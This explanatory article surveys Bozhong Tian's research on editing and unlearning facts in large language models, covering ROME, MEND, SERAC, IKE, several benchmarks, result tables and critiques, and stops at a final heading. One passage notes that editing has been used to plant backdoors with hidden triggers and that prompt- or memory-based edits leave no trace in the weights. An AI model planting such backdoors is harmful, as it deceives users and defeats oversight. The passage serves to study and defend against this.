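# Bozhong Tian's work on editing and unlearning knowledge in large language models

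## What does Bozhong Tian work on, and what does it mean to edit a model's knowledge?

Bozhong Tian (田博忠) is a researcher in natural language processing. He mainly studies how to change or remove individual pieces of knowledge in a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, after it has been trained. He did most of this work with ZJUNLP, a research group at Zhejiang University. By 2024 his papers also listed the Chinese technology company Tencent as an affiliation, and an April 2026 paper lists only Tencent.

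Six papers make up the core of Tian's work. He is first author of one, *To Forget or Not?* by Tian, Liang and colleagues (2024), on making a model forget private or copyrighted material. He is an equal contributor to two others. *Can We Edit Multimodal Large Language Models?* by Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the MMEdit test for models that read images, and *InstructEdit* by Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2024) trained one editor for several kinds of task. His page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists him first on the InstructEdit preprint and second on the conference version.

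He is the third-listed author on the other three, which are a survey of the field, *Editing Large Language Models* by Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023); a software package, *EasyEdit* by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023); and the study that introduced the KnowEdit benchmark, *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* by Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024). According to the contribution note in the last of these, Tian was one of five people who started and organized the research, and he helped build the benchmark and run the experiments, while others drafted the paper. Every paper in *Bozhong Tian*, the ACL Anthology's list of his conference publications, has several authors, so the arguments in them are joint work.

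He has since co-written papers on hallucination in image-reading models (*MLLM can see?* by Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), on detecting harmful content in Chinese (*ChineseHarm-Bench* by Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) and on searching through possible chains of reasoning (*PRISM-MCTS* by Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026).

### Why nobody can simply look up a wrong fact and correct it

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. It turns the text into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies them by large tables of numbers called weights. GPT-2 XL, which much of the early editing research used, has 1.5 billion weights.

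Training sets these numbers. The training program shows the model a passage, compares the predicted next word with the real one, and calculates how the error would change if each weight moved a little. These calculated values are together called the gradient. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process over a huge amount of text.

Training does not assign each fact its own location in the model. To complete a sentence about the Space Needle with "Seattle", a model does arithmetic on a great many weights, and it uses the same weights in answers about other things. Zhang and colleagues call this knowledge "distributed and entangled". Several studies suggest that the feed-forward part of each layer, a pair of weight tables that processes one position in the text at a time, works rather like a memory in which a key calls up a value.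 But Zhang and colleagues also report that some researchers think these parts may show readable patterns without storing knowledge in any ordinary sense.

The obvious way to correct a wrong fact is to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the corrected version. Wang and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation and that, with only a handful of examples, the model tends to overfit, learning the examples themselves but little that carries over to related questions. It may also lose abilities it had before.

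### What counts as a successful edit

Knowledge editing, or model editing, means changing what a trained model says about a chosen fact without retraining it and without altering unrelated answers. Yao and colleagues put this into a formula. Let f be the original model, xₑ a question, and yₑ the answer it should give but does not yet give. Around this pair lies an editing scope, I(xₑ, yₑ), which usually holds the question and its equivalents, such as rephrasings. Unrelated inputs form a second set, O(xₑ, yₑ). The edited model f′ should then satisfy two conditions:

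- f′(x) = yₑ for every x in I(xₑ, yₑ)
- f′(x) = f(x) for every x in O(xₑ, yₑ)

The second condition requires the model to keep its old behaviour, whether or not it was correct. If the model named the wrong capital for Australia before the edit, it should give the same wrong answer afterwards.

The survey took the idea of a scope from *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022), which defined it more broadly. In that paper's example, an edit makes Boris Johnson the answer to a question about the British prime minister, and the scope includes the question of which country Johnson leads. The survey's first condition excludes that question because it requires the same answer yₑ throughout the scope, and "Boris Johnson" is not the name of a country. The KnowEdit study's version is stricter still. It requires all knowledge other than the edited item to stay the same,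 which, read literally, would rule out changes even to facts that follow from the edit. Yao and colleagues evaluate such consequences with a separate set of questions and a separate measure.

Their worked example is about Watts Humphrey, an American software engineer. The edit changes the model's answer to "What university did Watts Humphrey attend?" from Trinity College to the University of Michigan. They then evaluate the edit on four measures.

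*Reliability* is the share of edited questions to which the model gives the new answer. In this example, the original question should now yield Michigan. *Generalization* is the share of rephrased questions that get the new answer, so "Where did Watts Humphrey go to university?" should also yield Michigan. *Locality* is the share of unrelated questions whose answers stay the same, such as which continent a mountain is on. *Portability* is the share of questions about the edited fact's consequences that the model answers consistently with the edit. Asked which city Humphrey lived in as a student, the model should now say Ann Arbor instead of Dublin.

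A model can pass the first three tests and fail the fourth. It would then give the University of Michigan as Humphrey's university but still give Dublin as the city where he lived. Such a failure would mean little if the model had never learned where the University of Michigan is, so Yao and colleagues kept a question only if the model already had the linking fact. They tested this by checking whether the right answer was among the model's ten most likely completions. GPT-4 wrote the questions and people checked them.

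Portability also covers two simpler tests. The first uses another name for the subject, so after an edit about the gene PRDM16, the tester asks about "PR domain containing 16". The second reverses the relation. If an edit changes Nebaioth's father from Ishmael to Babur, the model should name Nebaioth when asked for Babur's son.

### Three ways to make the change

Wang and colleagues sort the methods into three families, according to where the edit ends up.

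**Memory-based editing** stores edits outside the model's weights and leaves the weights unchanged. SERAC, the method of Mitchell and colleagues, adds a list of edits, a scope classifier and a counterfactual model. When a question comes in, the classifier estimates the probability that it falls within the scope of each stored edit. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, the counterfactual model receives the question with the corresponding edit and answers it. Otherwise, the original model answers.

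This keeps edits from interfering with one another, since only one is used at a time. But it also means that a much weaker network answers the questions affected by edits. When Yao and colleagues ran SERAC on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, their counterfactual model had 162 million. If the classifier flagged the question about Humphrey's city at all, that small network would have to answer it, and it may well not have learned where the University of Michigan is.

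IKE, short for in-context knowledge editing, puts the new fact into the prompt along with worked examples that it retrieves by similarity to the fact, and it needs no second model. Copy examples show the model when to repeat the new fact, update examples show when to apply it to a differently worded question, and retain examples show when to leave an answer alone. Yao and colleagues used 32 examples per edit. Because IKE changes only the input, it also works on models that outsiders can use only through a company's interface.

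GRACE attaches a codebook to one layer inside the network. When the numbers passing through that layer match a stored entry, GRACE replaces them with numbers that lead to the new answer. EasyEdit and InstructEdit classify GRACE as memory-based, while the survey classifies it as a method that adds parameters to the model.

**Locate-then-edit** methods look for the weights thought to hold a fact and change them directly. The best known is ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They began with an experiment called causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal and yields "Seattle". In the second, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", and the model usually stops giving the right answer. The third repeats the noisy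 run but restores one internal state to its value from the first run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that state matters for recalling the fact.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last piece of the subject's name, raised it by 8.7 points. Most of the effect at that position came from the feed-forward parts of the middle layers, which had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention, the mechanism that moves information between words.

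ROME therefore edits one of those feed-forward parts. It treats the second weight table, W, as a memory in which multiplying W by a key k gives a value v. For the Humphrey edit, the steps would be as follows.

1. Compute a key k\* that stands for the subject, by running "Watts Humphrey" through the model after various short random openings and averaging the result.
2. Search for a value v\* that makes the model answer "University of Michigan" when the layer outputs it. A penalty term keeps the model's completions of "Watts Humphrey is a" close to what they were.
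3. Replace W with W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ. Here C summarizes the keys that the layer meets in ordinary Wikipedia text, and Λ is proportional to the gap between v\* and what the layer returned before.

The third step has an exact solution. The new table returns v\* for k\* and otherwise changes the stored pairs as little as possible, in the least-squares sense. The added matrix is rank-one, meaning it is the product of one column and one row of numbers. The key comes from the subject's name, so there is no obvious reason for a question that starts with the University of Michigan to trigger the new value. ROME also inserts only one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers (six in the survey's GPT-J experiments) and can insert hundreds or thousands of facts at once.

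**Hypernetwork editors**, which the papers also call meta-learning methods, train a second network to turn a requested edit into a change of weights. MEND starts from the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning would use for the new answer. Used directly, that gradient tends to disturb other answers, so MEND learns to transform it into an update that disturbs them less. A full gradient has as many entries as there are weights, far too many for a small network to handle. For a single example, however, the gradient of one weight table is the product of two much shorter lists, the layer's input and the error signal coming back to it. MEND transforms the two lists and multiplies them together again. Once the editor is trained, each edit is quick, but the training needs its own data and must be repeated for every new model.

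### Editing and unlearning

Knowledge unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer reveals selected knowledge. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a kind of editing, which they divide into inserting, modifying and erasing facts. In practice, unlearning poses a different problem from other edits because there is no correct answer to test for, only an answer that must not appear. A model that produces nonsense can pass that test.

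The definition of an edit separates one fact from unrelated ones, but Tian and colleagues divide what a model knows about a single person into the Unlearn Scope, the knowledge to forget, and the Retention Scope, the knowledge to keep. For example, where J.K. Rowling lives belongs to the Unlearn Scope, and her best-known book belongs to the Retention Scope.

The choice of method matters more for removing a home address than for updating a footballer's club. A memory-based edit leaves the old fact in the weights, so anyone who removes the added memory can recover it.

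### The case for editing, and the authors' warning

The authors' first argument for editing is the cost of retraining. A model's knowledge stops at the end of its training, and training a new model every time the world changes is slow and expensive. The field's own examples have quickly become outdated. In 2022, Mitchell and colleagues edited a model to name Boris Johnson as prime minister, and the demonstration in EasyEdit edits one to name Joe Biden as president of the United States. Both men have since left office.

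Besides retraining, another alternative to editing is to put the correct fact into the prompt. Wang and colleagues object that models do not reliably follow what a prompt tells them and that prompts have limited room. But their own list of editing methods includes IKE, which is itself a kind of prompting, so the objection applies to it about as much as to any other kind. The objection is a better argument for changing the weights than for editing in general.

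Another hope is that edits could suppress harmful or private output. Yao and colleagues say only that editing "could help". Zhang and colleagues argue that if a method rewrites the model's weights, users cannot get round the change even if they have those weights. But they concede that the side effects are not under control, because nobody yet understands well enough how models store knowledge. They add that most edits for safer output work on single words, so a model edited to avoid the word "bomb" will also struggle to warn people against building one.

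Knowledge editing can also be misused. The survey closes by warning that ill-intentioned editing could lead a model to produce harmful or inappropriate output, and it calls for safeguards without naming any. Zhang and colleagues cite work that used editing to plant backdoors, which are hidden triggers for behaviour an attacker chooses. Edits made with ROME are partly traceable. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how the rank-one form of the update can reveal which layer someone edited, and how the altered weights can indicate the kind of fact that changed. An edit made with SERAC or IKE would leave no such trace, because neither method changes the model's weights.

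## How well do editing methods work when they are tested?

Most early papers on editing used models with fewer than a billion weights, and their tests differed from paper to paper. Yao and colleagues ran the same tests on nine editing methods and a fine-tuning baseline. Their main models were T5-XL, with 3 billion weights, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. They also tested ROME, MEMIT and IKE on two larger models, OPT-13B and GPT-NeoX-20B.

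The facts came from two datasets, ZsRE and CounterFact. ZsRE consists of factual questions, which are rephrased by translating them into another language and back. CounterFact consists of false statements for the model to adopt, and its locality tests use facts of the same kind as the edited one, which makes side effects easier to catch. The testers edited one fact at a time, tested the model, and undid the edit before making the next.

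These are the results for GPT-J on ZsRE, in per cent. FT-L fine-tunes only the layer that ROME would edit. The last column covers one-hop questions, such as the one about the city where Watts Humphrey studied.

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | One-hop portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-L | 54.70 | 49.20 | 37.24 | 1.34 |
| SERAC | 90.16 | 89.96 | 99.90 | 5.53 |
| IKE | 99.96 | 99.87 | 59.21 | 55.38 |
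| MEND | 98.15 | 97.66 | 97.39 | 11.34 |
| ROME | 99.18 | 94.90 | 99.19 | 50.91 |
| MEMIT | 99.23 | 87.16 | 99.62 | 52.74 |

After a ROME edit, GPT-J gave the new answer about 99% of the time but correctly answered questions about what follows from it only about half the time. With SERAC, the two figures were 90% and under 6%. Yao and colleagues attribute this drop to SERAC's classifier and to the small model that answers in GPT-J's place.

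ROME did even worse when the test used another name for the subject (37.42%), as expected, since it computes its key from the name. On reversed relations, ROME scored 46.42%, MEND scored zero, and IKE scored 92.96%. But IKE puts the new fact in the prompt, so reversing it is closer to reading comprehension than to recall.

Reliability alone can be a badly misleading measure of an editing method. On CounterFact, FT-L made GPT-J give the new answer 99.90% of the time but preserved only 1.02% of the unrelated answers.

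### Why ROME failed on one model and wore out on another

Size was not the obstacle. On GPT-NeoX-20B, ROME's reliability on ZsRE was 99.34%. On the smaller OPT-13B it was 22.23%, and MEMIT's was 7.95%.

Both methods need C⁻¹, the inverse of the matrix C that summarizes the keys a layer normally receives. C has an inverse only if multiplying by it loses no information. If the keys leave some direction unused, for instance because one of their entries is always zero, C turns everything in that direction into zero, and no matrix can recover it. Yao and colleagues found that C had no inverse for OPT-13B, so they tried a least-squares approximation, which gave poor results.

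All these figures come from models carrying a single edit. When the testers accumulated edits in the same model, ROME still worked well after 10 edits but had degraded by 100. MEND was already failing at 10, while SERAC, which doesn't change the model's weights, stayed stable. Yao and colleagues explain that each change moves the model further from its original state. Zhang and colleagues add that ROME keeps editing the same layer, using calculations based on the unedited model. MEMIT could insert 1,000 facts in one batch and remain reliable, with some loss of locality, so the number of facts does not fully explain the degradation.

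### EasyEdit and the trouble with a single score

Comparing methods used to take a lot of programming because each had its own code and input format. EasyEdit gives them all one function, which takes a model and an edit request and returns the edited model. A training module trains the extra networks that methods such as MEND and SERAC need, and an evaluation module computes the same measures for every method. One setting controls whether the program restores the original weights after each edit, so the same script can test single or sequential edits. EasyEdit's 2025 successor, EasyEdit2, steers a model's behaviour while the model runs, without changing its weights.

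Wang and colleagues used EasyEdit to test eight methods on LLaMA-2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, with questions from ZsRE. ROME reached 92.45% reliability, SERAC 99.49% and IKE 100%, compared with 56.94% for the fine-tuning method FT-L. They concluded that editing beats fine-tuning on reliability and generalization.

GRACE had 99.22% reliability, perfect locality and 0.43% generalization. It corrected the answer to the exact question in the edit, but almost never when the question was reworded. On reliability and locality alone, it would have ranked just behind SERAC.

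GRACE's portability was surprisingly close to ROME's, at 56.87% compared with 57.47%. GRACE's edits fail when someone rephrases the question, so they can hardly help with questions about the edit's consequences. The most likely explanation is that the unedited model would have scored about the same, in which case ROME's edits added little to its score.

### KnowEdit, and where a model keeps a fact

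KnowEdit, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, tests a wider range of changes. The table gives the number of test cases in each dataset and the success rates on Llama-2-7B-chat. The success rates cover both the edited question and its rephrasings.

| Dataset | What the edit should do | Test cases | ROME | FT-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiData recent | Add facts that entered Wikidata after July 2022 | 1,266 | 97.18 | 100.00 |
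| ZsRE | Change the answer to a factual question | 1,230 | 96.77 | 99.98 |
| WikiBio | Replace invented sentences in biographies | 1,392 | 96.08 | 100.00 |
| WikiData counterfact | Insert false facts about well-known subjects | 885 | 98.57 | 100.00 |
| ConvSent | Change the sentiment expressed on one topic | 800 | 45.79 | 46.10 |
| Sanitation | Stop giving out a piece of private information | 80 | 85.00 | 75.00 |

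The study groups methods by analogy with human learning. In "recognition", the model uses a new fact supplied from outside, as with SERAC and IKE. In "association", the method merges a representation of the fact into the network's internal activations, as GRACE does. In "mastery", the method changes the weights, as ROME, MEMIT, MEND and fine-tuning do. The results give little support to the analogy. On the recent Wikidata facts, the model was better able to use facts edited with SERAC (63.52% portability) than those "mastered" with ROME (55.25%).

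Zhang and colleagues judged FT-M the best method overall. It fine-tunes the same layer as FT-L but trains on the answer in the usual way, whereas FT-L uses the model's prediction at a single position to raise the probability of every word in the answer at once. This change raised success on the recent facts from 55.75% to 100%. The earlier conclusion that editing beats fine-tuning therefore held for one poor version of fine-tuning.

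Opinions were much harder to change than facts, and no method scored above 63% on ConvSent, the test of changing opinions. Five edits in a row did little harm to scores on general benchmarks, except that FT-L lowered the score on TriviaQA, a quiz dataset, from 45.39 to 34.60. After 1,000 edits, ROME, FT-L and AdaLoRA all scored much lower on every measure.

The published scores also improved in a later version of the paper, after the authors fixed bugs in EasyEdit's code for ROME and MEMIT. Two of the critical studies discussed below also used EasyEdit, so an error in it can affect results across much of the field.

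The study also examined causal tracing, which ROME uses to locate a fact in the model. Zhang and colleagues traced three facts about the Japanese pop group SMAP: that it came from Japan, that its language was Japanese, and what type of group it was. The second fact follows from the first and the third is unrelated, yet all three traces pointed to roughly the same layers. A wider comparison also found little difference between related and unrelated facts. They conclude that tracing seems to find the area for the subject rather than for the whole fact. ROME can still work, because the layer it edits may be a convenient place to intervene even if the fact is not stored there.

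### What happens when the model writes its own answer

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether methods with near-perfect scores on the usual editing tests also do well on ordinary question answering. They collected 19,249 questions from three standard datasets, kept the ones each model got wrong, and used six methods to insert the right answers. After editing, Llama-2-7B-chat answered 38.5% correctly on average, compared with about 96% on the usual editing tests.

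The new questions were only slightly harder. On the old ZsRE questions, the change of test alone took average reliability from 95.6% to 43.8%.

One difference between the tests is *teacher forcing*, in which the tester supplies the correct answer one word at a time while the model is answering. Suppose an edit should make the model answer "Horacio Coppola" when asked whom the photographer Grete Stern married, but the edited model begins with "Walter". The tester marks that word wrong, replaces it with "Horacio", and asks for the next one. The model then produces "Coppola" and scores 50%. Without the correction, it would have continued from "Walter" and got nothing right. The tester also stops after two words, the length of the correct answer, and so never sees what the model would have said next.

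That second practice matters more, at least for ROME. In a controlled test on Llama-3-8B with bare questions, ROME scored 98.5% under teacher forcing and 96.7% when the model wrote its own answer of the same length. With another language model as judge, the score was 95.4%. When the model could write until it stopped by itself, the score fell to 47.8%. One edited model gave "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" as the first Nobel laureate in physics and then kept repeating the name. Another correctly answered "April 1st" but then said that the day ended at noon on April 2nd.

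The 38.5% figure is a fair estimate of what a user would get, but it probably understates how often the model learned the edited fact, because a model that keeps repeating a right answer has failed to stop rather than failed to learn.

GRACE had a different weakness. Adding a task instruction before the question cut its score from 99.8% to 41.2%, even with teacher forcing.

### Collapse under many edits, and the case for using the prompt

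After 1,000 sequential edits, the same group found that reliability averaged 9.3% across all methods except FT-M. ROME scored 0.1% on all three models. FT-M scored 40.5%, but on Llama-3-8B it preserved only 0.4% of the unrelated answers. GRACE preserved all the unrelated answers but got only about 2% of the edited ones right.

If changing the weights is this fragile, one could instead give the model the fact when it needs it. He, Song and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version of this, Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), in *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*. SCR stores new facts as text, searches them when a question arrives and adds any relevant ones to the prompt.

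One test compared SCR with twelve editing methods and had each model write its own answers. After Llama-3.1-8B had received the whole ZsRE set one edit at a time, ROME and MEND scored zero on every measure, while SCR had 84.40% reliability and 46.41% portability. IKE scored higher than SCR, but the test gave IKE the right fact every time, whereas SCR had to find the fact itself.

The best weight-editing method was AlphaEdit, which adjusts each change so that it should not affect the knowledge to be preserved. It kept 69.49% reliability but only 8.56% portability, not far above the unedited model's 3.68%.

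Weight edits also damaged other abilities. A small reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek averaged 53.47% on five mathematics benchmarks before editing. After 10 ROME edits it averaged 50.73%, and after 100 it scored zero. AlphaEdit was again the exception, with the model averaging 53.12% after 100 edits.

Reasoning models can also give the edited answer and then replace it as they continue reasoning. One edit was meant to make "Dagobert" the father of Eteocles, a figure in Greek myth. The model wrote the name, followed it with "Wait, no" and ended up answering Clovis I.

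SCR has side effects too. On the false Wikidata facts, it cut Llama-2's accuracy on unrelated questions from 29.68% to 11.63%, presumably because the search brought up irrelevant facts. It also got fewer than half of the consequences right. Still, its performance did not collapse as the number of facts grew, and users can withdraw a correction by deleting a line of text.

### Fine-tuning makes a comeback

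Soon after *The Mirage of Model Editing*, some of the same researchers argued in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) that the collapse came largely from bad training practice. They noticed that editing studies fine-tuned a model on one fact until it had learned it, then moved to the next without returning, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model goes through the whole set repeatedly and learns a little from each fact every time.

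That change of order alone raised FT-M's reliability on Llama-3-8B from 75.3% to 99.7% after 1,000 ZsRE edits, and AdaLoRA's from 3.8% to 90.5%. Updating the weights from several facts at once, instead of one at a time, also greatly reduced the damage FT-M did to the model's general abilities.

The researchers then compared different places in the models to make the edit, including 160 in Llama-3-8B. Almost any place gave near-perfect reliability, which fits the doubts Zhang and colleagues had about locating facts. The choice of place had more effect on how well edits carried over to rephrased questions and how much general ability the model lost. The resulting method, LocFT-BF, sustained 100,000 edits and worked on models with up to 72 billion weights without sacrificing general abilities.

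This is strong evidence that weights can absorb many edits. But the method retrains on earlier facts, so the user has to keep them all. When a new fact arrives, the user adds it to the collection and trains again, or waits until there are enough for a batch. The authors reply that this training requires few resources. They also chose how and where in the model to train based on reliability, generalization and general ability, but not portability, where weight editing had looked weakest.

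### Is editing the wrong remedy?

In *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon*, an opinion paper that deliberately includes no experiments, Pinter and Elhadad (2023) object to editing however well a method scores. They argue that a language model is trained to continue text plausibly, which includes repeating common mistakes. If most people wrote that Los Angeles was the capital of California, a model that did the same would be working as intended. In their view, correcting such errors one by one encourages people to trust the model as a source of facts, which it was never built to be.

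Wikidata had more than 107 million entries in October 2023, and facts change faster than anyone could edit them into a model. Someone must therefore choose which facts to correct, and that choice introduces bias. Testers must also choose which unrelated facts to check, and they are likely to miss damage to obscure ones.

Some questions have no right answer for an edit to insert. If a user asks which government agency faked the moon landing, the model should challenge the question, and replacing one answer with another would not help. This limits what editing can do for both accuracy and safety, since much harmful output does not come from a single wrong answer that an edit could replace.

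Pinter and Elhadad would rather keep facts in an outside store that the model can retrieve from and cite. They admit that a model may still repeat what it learned in training instead of using what it retrieves. They accept editing as a tool for studying how models work and for testing their robustness.

Defenders of editing can partly answer the argument from scale. LocFT-BF's 100,000 edits equal less than 0.1% of the number of Wikidata entries, but nobody needs to edit facts that a model already has right. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), who criticise editing in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, also say there that it now seems necessary, because changes to the original training or to fine-tuning have not dealt efficiently with outdated, sensitive or mistaken information.

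The same paper notes that it can be unclear what a model should infer from a new fact, a problem that more edits will not solve. For example, if a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it could infer that both are American, that both are Canadian, or something else. Philosophers have no agreed rule for such cases, so a portability test has no agreed answer to score against. Putting the fact in the prompt does not resolve this.

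The defenders' best case remains the model whose weights other people can download, since a corrected database does not travel with them.

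## Can one editor handle many tasks, and can models that read images be edited?

A hypernetwork editor such as MEND often fails on kinds of edit it wasn't trained on. Zhang and colleagues measured this in *InstructEdit*. An editor trained on ZsRE, the set of factual questions, reached 96.62% reliability on new questions of the same kind. On those questions, an editor trained on CounterFact's false statements reached about 40%, and one trained on Recent, KnowEdit's set of facts newly added to Wikidata, reached about 10%.

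To address this, the researchers put a short description of the task in front of every input. For ConvSent, the description names the task and says that it teaches the chatbot to sound a certain way about a topic. GPT-4 wrote 20 descriptions for each task, the researchers kept the ten clearest, and GPT-4 then revised those based on a trial editor's scores. During training, the program picks one of the task's descriptions at random for each edit. The editor has the same design as MEND.

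The researchers trained a single editor on Recent, CounterFact and ConvSent, and kept ZsRE for testing. Using all of ConvSent unbalanced the training data and hurt performance, so they sampled 1,427 examples from it. In a preliminary experiment, the smaller sample raised reliability on unseen tasks from 18.23% to 25.55%.

To explain why the descriptions help, Zhang and colleagues plotted the directions of the editor's weight changes in two dimensions, leaving out their sizes. The directions for different tasks overlapped without descriptions but formed separate groups with them. Zhang and colleagues argue that the overlap makes an editor confuse one task with another. When they trained on more tasks, the overlap shrank further and reliability on ZsRE rose.

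The plots fit this account but do not prove it. The researchers focused on cases where older methods failed and InstructEdit succeeded. MEND also builds its update partly from a layer's input, which changes with the text at the start of the prompt, so some separation would probably appear even if it did not improve the edits. Giving the editor the description of the wrong task would be a more direct test.

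### Most of the headline gain comes from one test

The paper's abstract reports an average reliability gain of 14.86% over MEND. The table shows the underlying scores in per cent, along with results for LLaMA-2. Both editors were trained on the same three tasks.

| Test set | GPT2-XL, MEND | GPT2-XL, InstructEdit | LLaMA-2, MEND | LLaMA-2, InstructEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 74.26 | 80.81 | 84.15 | 84.39 |
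| Recent | 85.62 | 85.70 | 82.31 | 83.73 |
| ConvSent | 54.67 | 65.43 | – | – |
| ZsRE (not in training) | 40.79 | 82.83 | 76.95 | 76.57 |

The 14.86 is the mean of the four percentage-point differences on GPT2-XL (6.55, 0.08, 10.76 and 42.04). The average gain is only 5.80 points on the three tasks in the training mixture. The abstract then presents the unseen task as further evidence, although the average already includes it.

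On LLaMA-2, reliability on the unseen task, ZsRE, did not improve. MEND had already transferred fairly well to that task, leaving less room for improvement. The descriptions did bring smaller gains in generalization, from 67.89% to 70.11%, and in locality, from 90.14% to 94.16%.

On GPT2-XL, InstructEdit doubled MEND's reliability, but this gain did not extend to the consequences of an edit. On ZsRE's portability questions, which test those consequences, the unedited model scored 47.07%, MEND 45.08% and InstructEdit 40.84%.

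The evidence for transfer to new tasks comes mainly from GPT2-XL, a model from 2019, and from one dataset of short factual questions fairly similar to those in Recent and CounterFact. The editor also worked with new wordings of the descriptions, though somewhat less well than with familiar ones. Zhang and colleagues expect entirely new kinds of edit, such as edits across languages, to be harder.

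### What changes when the model also reads images

InstructEdit deals only with text. A model that answers questions about pictures can go wrong in more places. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, a connector converts these into a form the language model can process alongside words, and the language model writes the answer. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a model calls a barrier a ladder. The encoder may have failed to distinguish the two, or the language model may have picked the wrong word.

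Their benchmark, MMEdit, tests edits that correct a model's answers to questions about pictures (visual question answering) and its descriptions of pictures (image captioning). The researchers chose examples on which BLIP-2, a model with 3.8 billion weights, had done poorly. The test sets contain 2,093 questions and 1,000 captions.

To test whether an edit carries over to reworded text and new versions of a picture, the researchers had ChatGLM, a language model, reword the questions. It did badly with the very short prompts that ask for a caption, so they wrote 20 replacements by hand. They made the new pictures by giving the captions to Stable Diffusion, an image generator.

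MMEdit also splits locality into text locality, tested with general-knowledge questions without a picture, and image locality, tested with questions about unrelated pictures. These are the results for BLIP-2 on visual question answering, in per cent, counting only exact answers as successes in the first two columns.

| Method | Reliability | Rephrased questions | Text locality | Image locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
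| Fine-tuning, last language layer | 57.66 | 46.70 | 21.67 | 3.06 |
| Fine-tuning, connector | 60.56 | 49.79 | 100.00 | 8.47 |
| IKE | 99.71 | 91.59 | 48.79 | 2.53 |
| SERAC | 99.90 | 99.90 | 100.00 | 2.91 |
| MEND | 98.51 | 97.51 | 99.94 | 96.65 |

SERAC's scores are almost perfect except in the last column. It kept every answer to the text questions but changed about 97% of the answers about unrelated pictures. Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *VLKEB*, found the same pattern in five models and traced it to the wording of the questions. The text questions test general knowledge and look nothing like the edits, so SERAC's classifier leaves them to the original model. Questions about other pictures often resemble the edited question, so the classifier sends them to the substitute model.

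MEND was the only method in the table to do well on all four measures. It did worse on captions, with 80.00% reliability and 70.84% image locality.

### Tests with real photographs, named people and driving scenes

Huang and colleagues object that MMEdit's generated pictures, which are drawn from captions, may not match the content of the originals. One of MMEdit's questions is how many skyscrapers a picture shows, and a redrawn version could easily show a different number. Huang and colleagues also object that MMEdit does not test portability.

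Their benchmark, VLKEB, has 8,174 edits and uses real photographs, with two views of each person, place or thing. One example edit makes a model identify a photograph of the footballer Lionel Messi as Cristiano Ronaldo. When asked where the man in the picture plays, the edited model should say Saudi Arabia instead of the United States.

Most methods came close to 100% reliability, but few edits carried over to such consequences. MEND's portability averaged 35.9% across the five models, slightly below the 36.8% that the unedited models scored. IKE scored higher, between 44% and 65%. Editing the linking fact as well, such as where Ronaldo plays, raised portability for every method in that experiment, although part of SERAC's gain came from retrieving a stored answer without using the first edit.

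MEND also failed under sequential editing, much sooner than one would expect from the single-edit scores. It stopped producing valid numbers after about 14 edits in MiniGPT-4, 20 in LLaVA and 50 in BLIP-2.

MMEdit mostly tests general content, so a caption that describes the president as an old man arriving at a building could pass. *MIKE* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2024), which Tian co-authored, tests whether edits can teach a model to recognise particular people and things. Its dataset contains 1,103 people and things that the models had failed to recognise, with at least five images of each. After an edit based on one image, the model has to name the subject in another, write a caption that includes the name, or say whether the subject appears in a crowded scene.

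Captions were the hardest. On the smaller of two versions of BLIP-2, IKE scored 94.2% at naming subjects in new images and 8.8% at captions, while MEND scored 67.3% and 16.7%. MEND scored 50.3% on the yes-or-no question, about what guessing would give. Using several images per edit raised MEND's reliability on captions from 48.7% to 81.2%, although image locality tended to fall.

By 2025, ordinary fine-tuning was scoring above 95% on VLKEB's reliability and generality tests, and *MMKE-Bench* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced harder edits. Each edit consists of a picture and a written description instead of a single answer. The descriptions cover people and things, the meaning of actions such as a football referee's signals, and a user's own belongings and habits. Each test question asks about one detail. No method was best on every measure. IKE had the best average reliability on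 questions with pictures, but it scored only 61.54% on LLaVA-1.5 and 38.30% on BLIP-2.

SERAC now preserved over 99% of answers about unrelated pictures, but it seems to have done so by hardly ever applying an edit. On text-only questions about the edits, BLIP-2 scored 15.54% with SERAC, about the same as the 15.51% it scored after fine-tuning of the connector, which cannot affect text-only answers. Du and colleagues suggest that the high preservation may instead be due to accurate retrieval.

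Tian also co-wrote *ADS-Edit* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for models that interpret driving scenes. It pairs videos, multi-camera views and single images with questions about obstacles, traffic rules and what a vehicle should do next. The researchers scored answers both with teacher forcing and by having another language model judge what the model wrote freely.

On LLaVA-OneVision, the reliability of WISE, a memory-based method, fell from 99.10% with teacher forcing to 75.97% in free writing. The reliability of AdaLoRA and GRACE also fell, but that of putting the right answer in the prompt rose from 94.25% to 97.68%. WISE's failure rate of about one in four is poor for corrections to a driving system, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the methods need further work.

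Their test of similar scenes is also rather lenient. Finding comparable driving videos by hand would have taken too much work, so they paired scenes that shared a question and an answer, and checked a fifth of the pairs by eye. A model could therefore pass by learning to repeat the answer regardless of what the camera showed.

### Should an edit change how the model sees or what it says?

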